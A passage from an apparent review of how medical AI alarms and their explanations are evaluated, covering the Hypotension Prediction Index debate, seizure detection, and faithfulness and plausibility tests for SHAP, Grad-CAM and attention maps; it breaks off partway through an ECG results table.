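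The averages don't show how much performance varied between patients. In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the top five algorithms detected any seizures. HySEIZa v1 had the best average rank across patients despite a lower mean F1 than the winner (24% against 32%), but the difference in rank between the two was not statistically significant. Seizures that few algorithms detected were shorter (median 48 seconds) than those that most algorithms detected (median 118 seconds).

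Nearly all the developers had reported much higher scores on data they chose themselves. Leakage may explain some of the gap, but the Danish recordings were also harder than many public ones, because they included children and patients who could move around. One commercial program did better in an earlier study, reaching an F1 of 44%, but on different patients and under slightly more lenient rules. Every patient in the Danish dataset had at least one seizure in hospital, so the results may not show how often the alarms would disturb someone who goes for weeks without a seizure.

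### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Patients whose blood pressure falls too low during surgery have more kidney and heart damage afterwards. Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index analyses the pressure wave in an artery, outputs a number from 0 to 100, and triggers an alarm at 85. It is meant to warn staff before mean arterial pressure drops below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Its developers reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead.

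Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that the selection of cases had inflated the index's reported performance. The developers took positive cases from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of low pressure, regardless of the pressure at that moment. They took negative cases from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. Every reading below 75 in these data came before an episode, so an alarm set to sound below 75 would never have been false. In a real operation, pressure often dips to 72 and recovers. When Enevoldsen and Vistisen applied the same selection to simulated data, the AUROC of current pressure alone rose markedly.

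They asked for a test that compared the index with current pressure on the same readings. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, using data from 2,022 patients. Several members of the team work for the manufacturer, and others have received fees from it. The team took every usable reading outside an episode and checked whether low pressure followed within five minutes. The index's AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.957 under the original selection. The team concluded that the index predicts accurately with either method, but current pressure alone had an AUROC of 0.932.

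Two smaller studies also compared alarms. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024) observed 100 patients in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, and Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 patients in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*.

| Study | Measure | Index | Current pressure |
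|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | AUROC, within 5 minutes | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| Mulder and colleagues | AUROC, within 5 minutes | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mulder and colleagues | Precision of alarm | 32% | 33% (alarm at 72 mmHg) |
| Rellum and colleagues | Precision of instant alarm | 31% | 27% (alarm at 72 mmHg) |
| Rellum and colleagues | Precision of alarm lasting 40 seconds | 56% | 50% (alarm at 72 mmHg) |

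Davies and colleagues object that pressure trivially predicts itself, since it must pass through 70 mmHg to reach 65. Similarly, heart rate predicted its own fall below 60 beats per minute with an AUROC of 0.97. They also argue that the index does not merely mirror pressure, because it ranged from 7 to 98 when pressure was 75 mmHg. The index did 7.6% better than pressure on a reclassification score that counts both kinds of error equally. They warn that treating everyone at 72 mmHg would lead to overtreatment, since only 18% of cases developed low pressure within 15 minutes.

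The objection about triviality is a weak defence of the index. Staff can already see the pressure, so a new alarm has to improve on it, even if pressure predicts well for a simple reason. The 18% refers to readings of exactly 72, while a real alarm also sounds at lower readings, where the danger is greater. In the study by Mulder and colleagues, a pressure alarm set at 72 was right as often as the index alarm.

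The index does have the practical advantage that its monitor shows a pop-up warning only after the index has stayed at 85 or above for 40 seconds, which filters out brief dips. When Rellum and colleagues gave the pressure alarm the same delay, most of the difference in precision disappeared and the warning times were equal. They point out that hospitals cannot yet buy a pressure alarm with this delay and that nobody has tested one in a trial. The pop-up's average warning time was 2.6 minutes, much shorter than the 5 to 15 minutes used in the original validation.

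Trials have found that patients spend less time with low blood pressure when staff use the index. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (2025) reports an average reduction of 16 minutes. The comparison groups had standard monitoring. In a lung surgery trial described in *Year in Review 2025*, the index group also followed a fixed treatment plan. Such a trial cannot show whether a simple blood pressure alarm with the same plan would have worked as well.

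### What the explanation of an alarm has to show

A doctor who wants to check an alarm needs to see which stretch of the signal set it off and how that stretch differs from the patient's usual readings. She also needs to know whether the sensor was attached properly, because a loose strap can distort the signal.

It is difficult to find the part of an ECG that explains a classifier's diagnosis. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for generating counterfactual explanations, which replaces parts of a recording with parts of a typical recording from another diagnosis. The replaced parts are meant to show a cardiologist where to look, but the method altered 78% of the signal and so did little to narrow the search. The altered recording produced the intended diagnosis in 81% of cases overall, in 99% for heart attacks and in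 only 13% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The paper also cites a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology, 43% of which had not validated their explanations.

*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) compared two networks that look for a dangerously long QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the heart's main chambers contract and recover. One was trained on plain ECG traces and the other on the same traces with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical risk chart. The researchers tested both on 873 people with epilepsy, of whom 17 were at risk. The network trained on coloured traces flagged 85 of the 125 at-risk heartbeats, while the one trained on plain traces flagged 23.

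The coloured version also wrongly flagged 983 heartbeats. With nine or ten heartbeats per person, these could have come from anywhere between about 100 people and all 856 who were not at risk, so the number of people who would get a false alarm is unclear.

The researchers then applied eight attribution methods to the at-risk heartbeats. They measured faithfulness by altering the highlighted regions and seeing how much the risk score changed, localization by how well the highlights matched the QT region, and stability by adding small disturbances to the input. Explanations of the coloured version scored higher on nearly every comparison. But the 125 heartbeats came from only 17 people, and heartbeats from the same ten-second recording are very similar. The researchers therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling people instead of heartbeats, which made the intervals for faithfulness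 noticeably wider.

A standard approximation shows why. If $N$ heartbeats come in groups of $m$ per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between measurements from the same person, an average over them is only as precise as one over

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent heartbeats. With 125 heartbeats, about 7.4 per person and a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, the effective number is about 21. The correct interval is then about 2.5 times as wide as one that treats all 125 as independent.

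The results were similar at a second visit years later, but this is weak confirmation because the paper describes the participants as different in one passage and largely the same in another, and only seven of them were at risk. When the researchers considered only the 20 heartbeats that both networks had flagged correctly, the advantage in faithfulness disappeared, but the gains in localization and stability mostly remained. The better localization may partly reflect the design, since the colour fills the region that the explanations were supposed to highlight.

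Neither ECG method compares a patient with their own past. The colours come from a general risk chart, and the typical recordings come from other patients. But a resting pulse of 95 may be normal for one person and a warning sign for another whose pulse is usually 60. An evaluator could keep the current signal, replace the patient's history with another person's, and check whether the alarm and its explanation change. If they don't, the explanation should not describe the reading as unusual for this patient.

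Evaluations often exclude data affected by sensor problems. Davies and colleagues excluded unreliable signals, which made up 1.1% of the data from arterial catheters and 2.1% of the data from finger cuffs. Their results therefore do not cover alarms caused by a bad signal. Evaluators could test for these alarms by loosening one sensor on purpose while a second, secure one records the true signal. A good explanation would then attribute the alarm to the loose sensor instead of a change in the patient.

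## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

A heat map that highlights a tumour is plausible but not faithful if hiding the tumour would hardly change the network's output. Conversely, if a network diagnoses COVID-19 from the letters printed on a radiograph, a faithful explanation highlights the letters, which makes no medical sense but exposes the fault. Markus and colleagues split faithfulness into two requirements. Everything in the explanation must be true of the model, and the explanation must contain enough information to compute the output from the input. Attributions rarely contain enough information to compute a prediction, so tests of them mostly concern the first requirement.

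### How attributions arise

For images, most methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, which is very common in medical imaging, works at a coarser level, using feature maps from a late layer of the network. Each map records where a pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient for the chosen diagnosis and adds the maps together.

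Integrated gradients compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, which is often a black image. It moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The shares add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. But if the baseline is black, every black pixel in the image gets a share of zero, even if the network relies on it. Air looks dark on a radiograph, so a black baseline is a poor choice for explaining why a network detected a collapsed lung.

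For tabular records, SHAP gives each input a share called its Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known, and let $p$ be the number of inputs. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula measures how much the average output changes when input $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time.

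Suppose a ward has 100 patients, and a model estimates each one's risk of sudden deterioration.

| | High oxygen flow | Low oxygen flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 40 patients | 10 patients |
| Normal breathing | 10 patients | 40 patients |

The model outputs 30% for everyone who breathes fast and 10% for everyone else. It also receives the oxygen flow but does not use it. The average estimate is 20%, so for a patient with fast breathing and high oxygen flow, SHAP divides the difference of 10 percentage points among the inputs. Of the 50 patients with high oxygen flow, 40 breathe fast, so the average estimate for those 50 is 26%.

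| Order | Share of breathing rate | Share of oxygen flow |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate first | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Oxygen flow first | 30 − 26 = 4 | 26 − 20 = 6 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |

Oxygen flow gets 3 points although the model never uses it.

### Inputs that vary together

The result depends on how the unknown input is filled in. The calculation above averaged over patients with the same oxygen flow, most of whom breathe fast. The alternative is to draw the breathing rate from the whole ward, as if it were unrelated to oxygen flow. Knowing only the oxygen flow then leaves the average at 20%, so breathing rate gets all 10 points and oxygen flow gets none. Both results are Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions generally agree only when the inputs are independent, and they want every study to report which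 one it used.

In this example the second version correctly identifies the input that the model uses, but it relies on the model's output for combinations that few real patients have, such as normal breathing with high oxygen flow. Some combinations may be impossible. The hospital model in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) uses both vital signs and summaries of them, such as the minimum and the average. Filling these in separately can produce a patient whose minimum oxygen saturation is higher than the average. No patient in the training data had such values, but the model's output for them still affects the shares.

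One way around the problem is to give related inputs a joint share. Breathing rate and oxygen flow together get 10 points under either version. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and argues more generally for attributing to groups.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple check in 2018:

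1. Compute a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned.
3. Compute the map again for the same image.
4. Compare the two maps.

One test compares a method's explanations of a trained network with its explanations of the same network after the weights have been randomized. If they look alike, the method cannot be describing what the network learned. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) recounts that a method called guided backpropagation failed this test. It worked like an edge detector, tracing the outlines in the image regardless of the weights.

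Passing the check proves much less. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also produce a different map after scrambling.

### Deleting and restoring inputs

The deletion test checks whether the highlighted regions matter to the output:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their importance on the map.
2. Remove the top 5% and record the model's confidence in the diagnosis.
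3. Continue in steps of 5% until nothing is left.
4. Average the confidence over all steps. A low average means that the map ranked the important patches first.
5. Repeat with the patches in random order, for comparison.

The insertion test instead starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked patches first, so a high average is good.

Tests that remove part of the input have a weakness. Most models need a value for every input, so the evaluator has to replace what was removed, and the replacement may be unrealistic or carry its own meaning. A black square does not occur in ordinary scans, and a breathing rate of zero describes a patient who has stopped breathing. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) points out that deleting words from clinical notes can leave broken sentences that still get confident predictions. If the model's confidence drops,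 the evaluator can't tell whether the missing information or the replacement caused it.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the filler matters. They used a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three put a different value in the gap. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch from the network's calculations, which is possible because the network is a transformer and processes an image as separate patches. These are some of the average confidence scores (lower is better):

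| Order of deletion | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black filler, no method was clearly better than random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored slightly worse. With attention masking, all three methods in the table easily beat random order. The black value was far outside the range of real scans and lowered the score for random deletion from 0.512 to 0.355. Black patches evidently disrupted the network wherever they were placed, which hid the differences between good and bad maps.

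The comparison with methods that produce one map for all diagnoses is more informative than the change in ranking between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, whose confidence intervals overlap in every column. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Attention Rollout, whose maps do not depend on the diagnosis, scored 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from producing a separate map for each diagnosis.

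The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly. That doesn't invalidate the test, since even a poor model has a decision process to describe, but the methods may rank differently on a better model.

### Retraining without the top inputs

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the filler problem by letting the model get used to the gaps:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test data.
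2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing random pixels.

Several popular methods did about as badly as random choice. But the fixed value can still distort the test's results, as later researchers showed, and the new model may not rely on the same inputs as the old one. If the hospital in the example retrained its model without breathing rate, the new model could use oxygen flow instead, giving 26% to patients with high flow and 14% to the others. It would still separate many high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so an evaluator might conclude that breathing rate had not mattered much, although the original model used nothing else.

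### Planting a known signal

Evaluators rarely know what a real network relies on, but they can build one whose clue they know. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did so with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs:

1. Add a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it helps to tell them apart.
2. Make a second dataset in which half of each species has the watermark, so that it is useless, and a third without watermarks.
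3. Train networks on each dataset and check which ones use the watermark.
4. Show all the networks the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and measure how much importance each attribution method gives to that area.

The networks behaved as planned. Those trained with the helpful watermark had an AUROC of 0.92, which fell to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was useless. Those trained with the useless watermark scored 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

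The attributions hardly reflected this difference. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever dataset the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method, while the watermark's usefulness in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve the network, produced similar maps.

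Clark and colleagues also reversed the coding of the images, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks classified the photographs as well as before, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Coding may affect integrated gradients because the formula multiplies the gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

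They conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, drives these attributions more than what the network has learned does. This conclusion is slightly too strong for the networks that had never seen a watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the photographs had one, so the watermark affected their outputs and a faithful map should highlight it. The result for the useless watermark supports the conclusion better, although a network may need to process a watermark to ignore it.

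The experiment affects how to read medical saliency maps, although it used images of pets and a watermark is much easier to see than most signs of disease. The side markers in the COVID-19 radiographs were bright and sharp-edged, so a map might highlight them even if the network did not use them. Swapping the markers between images gave stronger evidence that the network used them.

### An audit of vision-language models

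A medical vision-language model answers written questions about an image. Developers often explain the answer with a heat map of attention, the weight the model gives to each part of the image when answering. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested such maps for chest X-rays in three ways.

A map that spreads over the whole chest overlaps with any box a radiologist draws. The audit therefore compared the radiologists' boxes on 637 X-rays with control boxes that were shifted, moved far away or given a random size. For MedGemma, Google's open medical model, the overlap score was 0.037 for the radiologists' boxes, lower than the scores of 0.042 to 0.052 for the control boxes.

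In 643 cases where radiologists had precisely outlined the abnormality, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its importance inside the outline.

The researchers covered each of 256 image patches with grey in turn and recorded how much this weakened the model's preference for its answer. Patches that received more attention tended to matter slightly less. The rank correlation between a patch's attention and the effect of covering it was −0.10 for MedGemma, −0.05 and −0.17 for two fine-tuned versions of it, and −0.12 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL.

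For another model, LLaVA-RAD, the correlation was +0.14. However, 99.1% of its answers stayed the same when it received only the text, so it hardly used the image and a map had little to explain. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. These results suggest that attention contains almost no information about which patches matter.

Every vision-language model failed at least one test. Sadanandan and Behzadan write that two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three, which would show that a good map can pass. But they published only the outline results for both classifiers, and deletion and insertion results for one. For that classifier, 21% of the importance fell inside the outlines, about the same as the best vision-language result. It scored 0.690 in the insertion test, against 0.666 for random order, a difference of 0.024.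 The effects for the vision-language models were no larger. The contrast between the two kinds of model is therefore weaker than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest.

The main evidence against the attention maps comes from hiding patches of the image. Radiologists' boxes and outlines show where they see disease, so comparing a map with them measures plausibility, and a map can miss the marked areas because the model used the wrong part of the image. Hiding patches measures what affects the output. This test has the same filler problem as the deletion test, but the researchers tried other fillers and never found a positive correlation.

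A model may still be using signs of the disease when its attention map is poor. CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model, provides no attention map, so the researchers covered either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size. The two had similar effects on one dataset, but on another, covering the radiologist's box weakened the answer much more, so the model was using the right region there.

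### Measuring agreement

If two methods give different explanations of the same prediction, a doctor has reason to doubt at least one of them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement and turned the answers into measures. Suppose two methods explain one patient's risk estimate as follows:

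| Input | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | +7 | 1 | +5 | 1 |
| Oxygen flow | +4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Pulse | +3 | 3 | +1 | 5 |
| Age | −2 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| Temperature | +1 | 5 | +2 | 4 |

Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ inputs that the two lists have in common. With $k = 3$, the lists share breathing rate and oxygen flow, so feature agreement is 2/3. Sign agreement counts only the shared inputs that move the risk in the same direction in both lists. Oxygen flow raises the risk in A and lowers it in B, so only breathing rate counts, and sign agreement is 1/3.

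Rank correlation uses all the inputs. If $d_i$ is the difference between an input's two ranks and $p$ is the number of inputs, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{p(p^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(0+1+4+4+1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.5$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0. For feature agreement, the level expected by chance depends on the number of inputs. Two random lists of three inputs out of five share 60% on average, so the 67% in this example is barely better than chance. With 30 inputs, chance agreement on the top three would be only 10%.

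The same calculations can be applied to two retrainings of one model, with the explanation method held constant, but they then measure stability, not faithfulness. An edge detector gives the same map after every retraining, even though the map describes none of the models.

### Disagreement in medical models

Brankovic and colleagues compared explanations of predictions in two hospital tasks, using two explanation methods, two types of model and five training runs. For patient deterioration, the explanations agreed on the most important input for 84% of patients, on the top two for 20% and on the top three for less than 3%. For readmission of children, they agreed on the most important input for 55% and on the top two for less than 1%. In the readmission task, SHAP explanations also agreed on the direction of effect for only 41% of all inputs, compared with 97% for the most important input.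 Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a neural network and a set of decision trees can rely on different inputs.

Other studies compared SHAP with LIME, which makes slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple equation to the outputs. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods had one to four of their top five inputs in common. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* also included permutation importance, which shuffles one input across all patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between methods was 0.11. Low agreement is less surprising here, because an input can affect one patient's estimate without mattering much to overall accuracy.

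For text, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found that explanation methods of the same family agreed most, but even SHAP and LIME had an average agreement of only 0.31. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident, so explanations may be least dependable in the uncertain cases where a doctor most wants them.

Even a ranking of models by stability can depend on the method. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared their saliency maps before and after the last stage of training. They used only images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They scored stability as the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either.

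| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network by one method and DenseNet201 by the other. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's score was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer could make its product look more stable by reporting only the better figure.

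Explanations can change after retraining because the method is unstable or because the model has changed, and a faithful explanation should change when the model does. Retraining often changes a model's predictions for individual patients even when its average scores stay the same. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, trained lung cancer models on samples of 13,460 British patients, with the share of cancer cases ranging from 50% down to 0.6%. SHAP and LIME explanations for the same 100 patients differed between the models. But the smallest share meant only 82 cancer cases, and two of the three types of model also predicted less well with so few, so the explanations may have differed because the models did.

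Correlated inputs make some of this instability unavoidable. If two inputs carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another may produce an equally good model that relies on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of the inputs can then describe each model correctly, stay the same across retrainings and also rank one input above the other in every pair. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when neither input consistently ranks higher. But if the hospital uses only one of those models, the average may not describe it.

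SHAP's ranking of inputs was stable in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, where the same five inputs, including two blood markers of inflammation or tissue damage, were in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamplings. But that ranking is an average over all the children, and the explanation for a single child could be less stable.

Data scientists have no agreed way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, 21 of whom had encountered these conflicts. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, participants described using an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

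### The impossibility theorem

Even a stable attribution may not show a doctor how the estimate would change if the patient's condition changed. Suppose a model uses only breathing rate, its average estimate is 10%, and a patient who takes 24 breaths a minute gets 15%. SHAP gives breathing rate a share of +5 points, which is 15 minus 10. This doesn't show whether the estimate would fall if the patient breathed a little more slowly. The share would be the same if the model's risk curve were falling at 24 breaths a minute, and then slightly slower breathing would raise the estimate.

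In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and the average or baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each share depends only on that input's curve.

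The theorem also requires that the type of model be flexible enough to bend freely away from the patient's own values, as neural networks can. Then for any share and any behaviour near the patient, some model has both. A user who looks only at the share and tries to infer whether the output would rise or fall therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss. In the worst case,

$$\text{recall} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

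where recall and specificity refer to the user's conclusions about the model, and random guessing already achieves a sum of 1. The same limit applies to the question of whether the model responds to an input at all, so a share of zero does not show that the model ignores the input.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, none of them clinical. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had indicated the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

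Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues, for example, describe it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. The theorem rules out using Shapley values, without further knowledge of the model, to infer what would happen if an input changed. It does not make them wrong as a way of dividing up a difference from the average.

Several options remain despite the theorem. Attributions give the right answer for a linear model, and the gradient is by definition reliable for very small changes. Researchers are also looking for methods that depend less on distant patients, such as *VARSHAP* (2025), which measures influence in the patient's neighbourhood.

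The most direct option is to run the model repeatedly with different values of the input in question. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a recall above 90%, if its output cannot change too abruptly. A single input, such as breathing rate, would need far fewer runs. The evaluator must still choose realistic values, because a patient with high oxygen flow and normal breathing may be unlike anyone in the model's training data.

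## Comparing explanations with medical knowledge

One public dataset of brain scans contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, point out that earlier researchers could predict the type from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. If a network relied on that information too, a saliency map that marked the tumour would satisfy a radiologist but misrepresent how the network made its prediction. An accurate map would mark healthy tissue, which would look like a mistake to the radiologist.

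Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation agrees with medical knowledge or expert judgement. Plausibility tests compare an explanation with a standard set by doctors, whereas deletion and randomization tests compare it with the model.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a radiologist outlines a tumour that covers 10 of the 100 squares in a scan, and two methods each produce a saliency map.

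| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Squares highlighted | 20 | 2 |
| Highlighted squares inside the outline | 8 | 2 |
| Position of the brightest square | Outside | Inside |
| Share of all attribution inside the outline | 45% | 70% |

Intersection over union divides the area that the map and the expert both marked by the area that either of them marked. If $H$ is the set of highlighted squares and $E$ the set inside the expert's outline,

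$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|}$$

Map A scores 8/22, or 0.36, and map B scores 2/10, or 0.20. The same map can get different scores depending on how bright a square must be to count as highlighted.

The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of images in which the brightest point lies inside the outline. Map B is a hit and map A a miss. The third measure is the share of attribution inside the outline. With $r_j$ as the positive attribution of square $j$, it is

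$$\text{Share inside} = \frac{\sum_{j \in E} r_j}{\sum_{j} r_j}$$

A map that spread its attribution evenly over the scan would score 10% here, but 40% if the tumour covered 40 squares. So scores for large and small tumours are not directly comparable.

Map A scores better on overlap, and map B on the other two measures. Overlap matters more to a surgeon who needs to know how far a tumour extends, while a radiologist who only wants to know where to look may prefer map B. The same conflict occurs with real images. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) describes a chest radiograph for which the map's overlap with the outlined fluid around the lung was only 0.078, but its brightest point was inside the outline.

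Doctors can also rate an explanation directly, for instance by scoring how well it fits the patient's condition from 1 to 5. CLIX-M, a checklist for evaluating medical explanations, includes rating scales. Ratings don't require an outline, so they also work for a list of blood values. However, a doctor who already agrees with the diagnosis may overrate any explanation that supports it.

### Saliency maps against radiologists

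Saporta's team created CheXlocalize, a set of chest radiographs with outlines of ten findings, to test seven saliency methods. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on the 668 test images. Three other radiologists, who knew which findings were present, drew their own outlines and picked the most representative point for each finding. Their agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark. The researchers scored maps only where the network had correctly detected a finding, so that wrong diagnoses would not lower a map's score.

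Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. But averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its hit rate was 66% lower. It also did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings, perhaps because it computes a 14 by 14 grid of values and stretches it over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

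Accurate classification didn't guarantee a good map. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the map's brightest point was on the device in only about 36% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the fault lay with the network, the saliency method or both. The network may have relied on the wrong part of the image, in which case the map was a useful warning. Or it may have relied on the right part and the map was wrong, so that a hospital relying on the map would reject a sound model. A good score is ambiguous too, because a method that always highlighted the middle of the chest would do well on enlarged hearts whatever part of the image the network used.

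A newer study, *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026), measured both plausibility and faithfulness for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. It compared maps with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 small tissue images. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, matched the outlines most closely, with an overlap of 0.52 for the best network, against 0.46 for SHAP. But SHAP scored highest for faithfulness, on a version of the deletion test.

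Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinics and SHAP for research that needs the most faithful explanation. This division is hard to defend if the clinic wants to check predictions, because a pathologist deciding whether to trust a result needs to know what the network based it on. Costa da Silva also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's AUROC and the overlap of its maps, and concludes that better classifiers produce better maps. However, the 15 data points behind the correlation come from only three networks, and the support devices in CheXlocalize are a clear counterexample.

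### Guideline regions on the ECG

For many heart conditions, guidelines specify which part of the ECG a doctor should examine, so evaluators can set a standard without outlining every recording. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, used such regions to compare 13 attribution methods. They trained four networks on a public collection of 21,799 recordings, each network to detect one condition, and then proceeded as follows:

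1. Two cardiologists marked the relevant region for each condition on a standardized heartbeat of 500 time steps. For atrioventricular block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers, this is the PR interval before the main spike. For ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, it is the ST segment just after the spike. For right and left bundle branch block, it is the spike itself, called the QRS complex.
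2. The researchers selected recordings in which the network had correctly detected the condition, computed the attributions, and resampled two heartbeats from each recording to 500 steps.
3. They added up the positive attributions over all heartbeats and all 12 leads (the separate traces of an ECG) and calculated the share inside the region, which they call coverage.
4. They corrected for the size of the region by comparing coverage $C$ with that of random attributions, $C_{\text{rand}}$:

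$$\text{Normalized coverage} = \frac{C - C_{\text{rand}}}{100\% - C_{\text{rand}}}$$

Zero means no better than chance, 100% means that all the attribution is inside the region, and a negative score means that the method avoids it. These are the results for five of the methods:

| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
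| LRP-ε with SIGN | 57% | 42% | 81% | 64% |
| Gradient × input | 35% | 16% | 85% | 79% |
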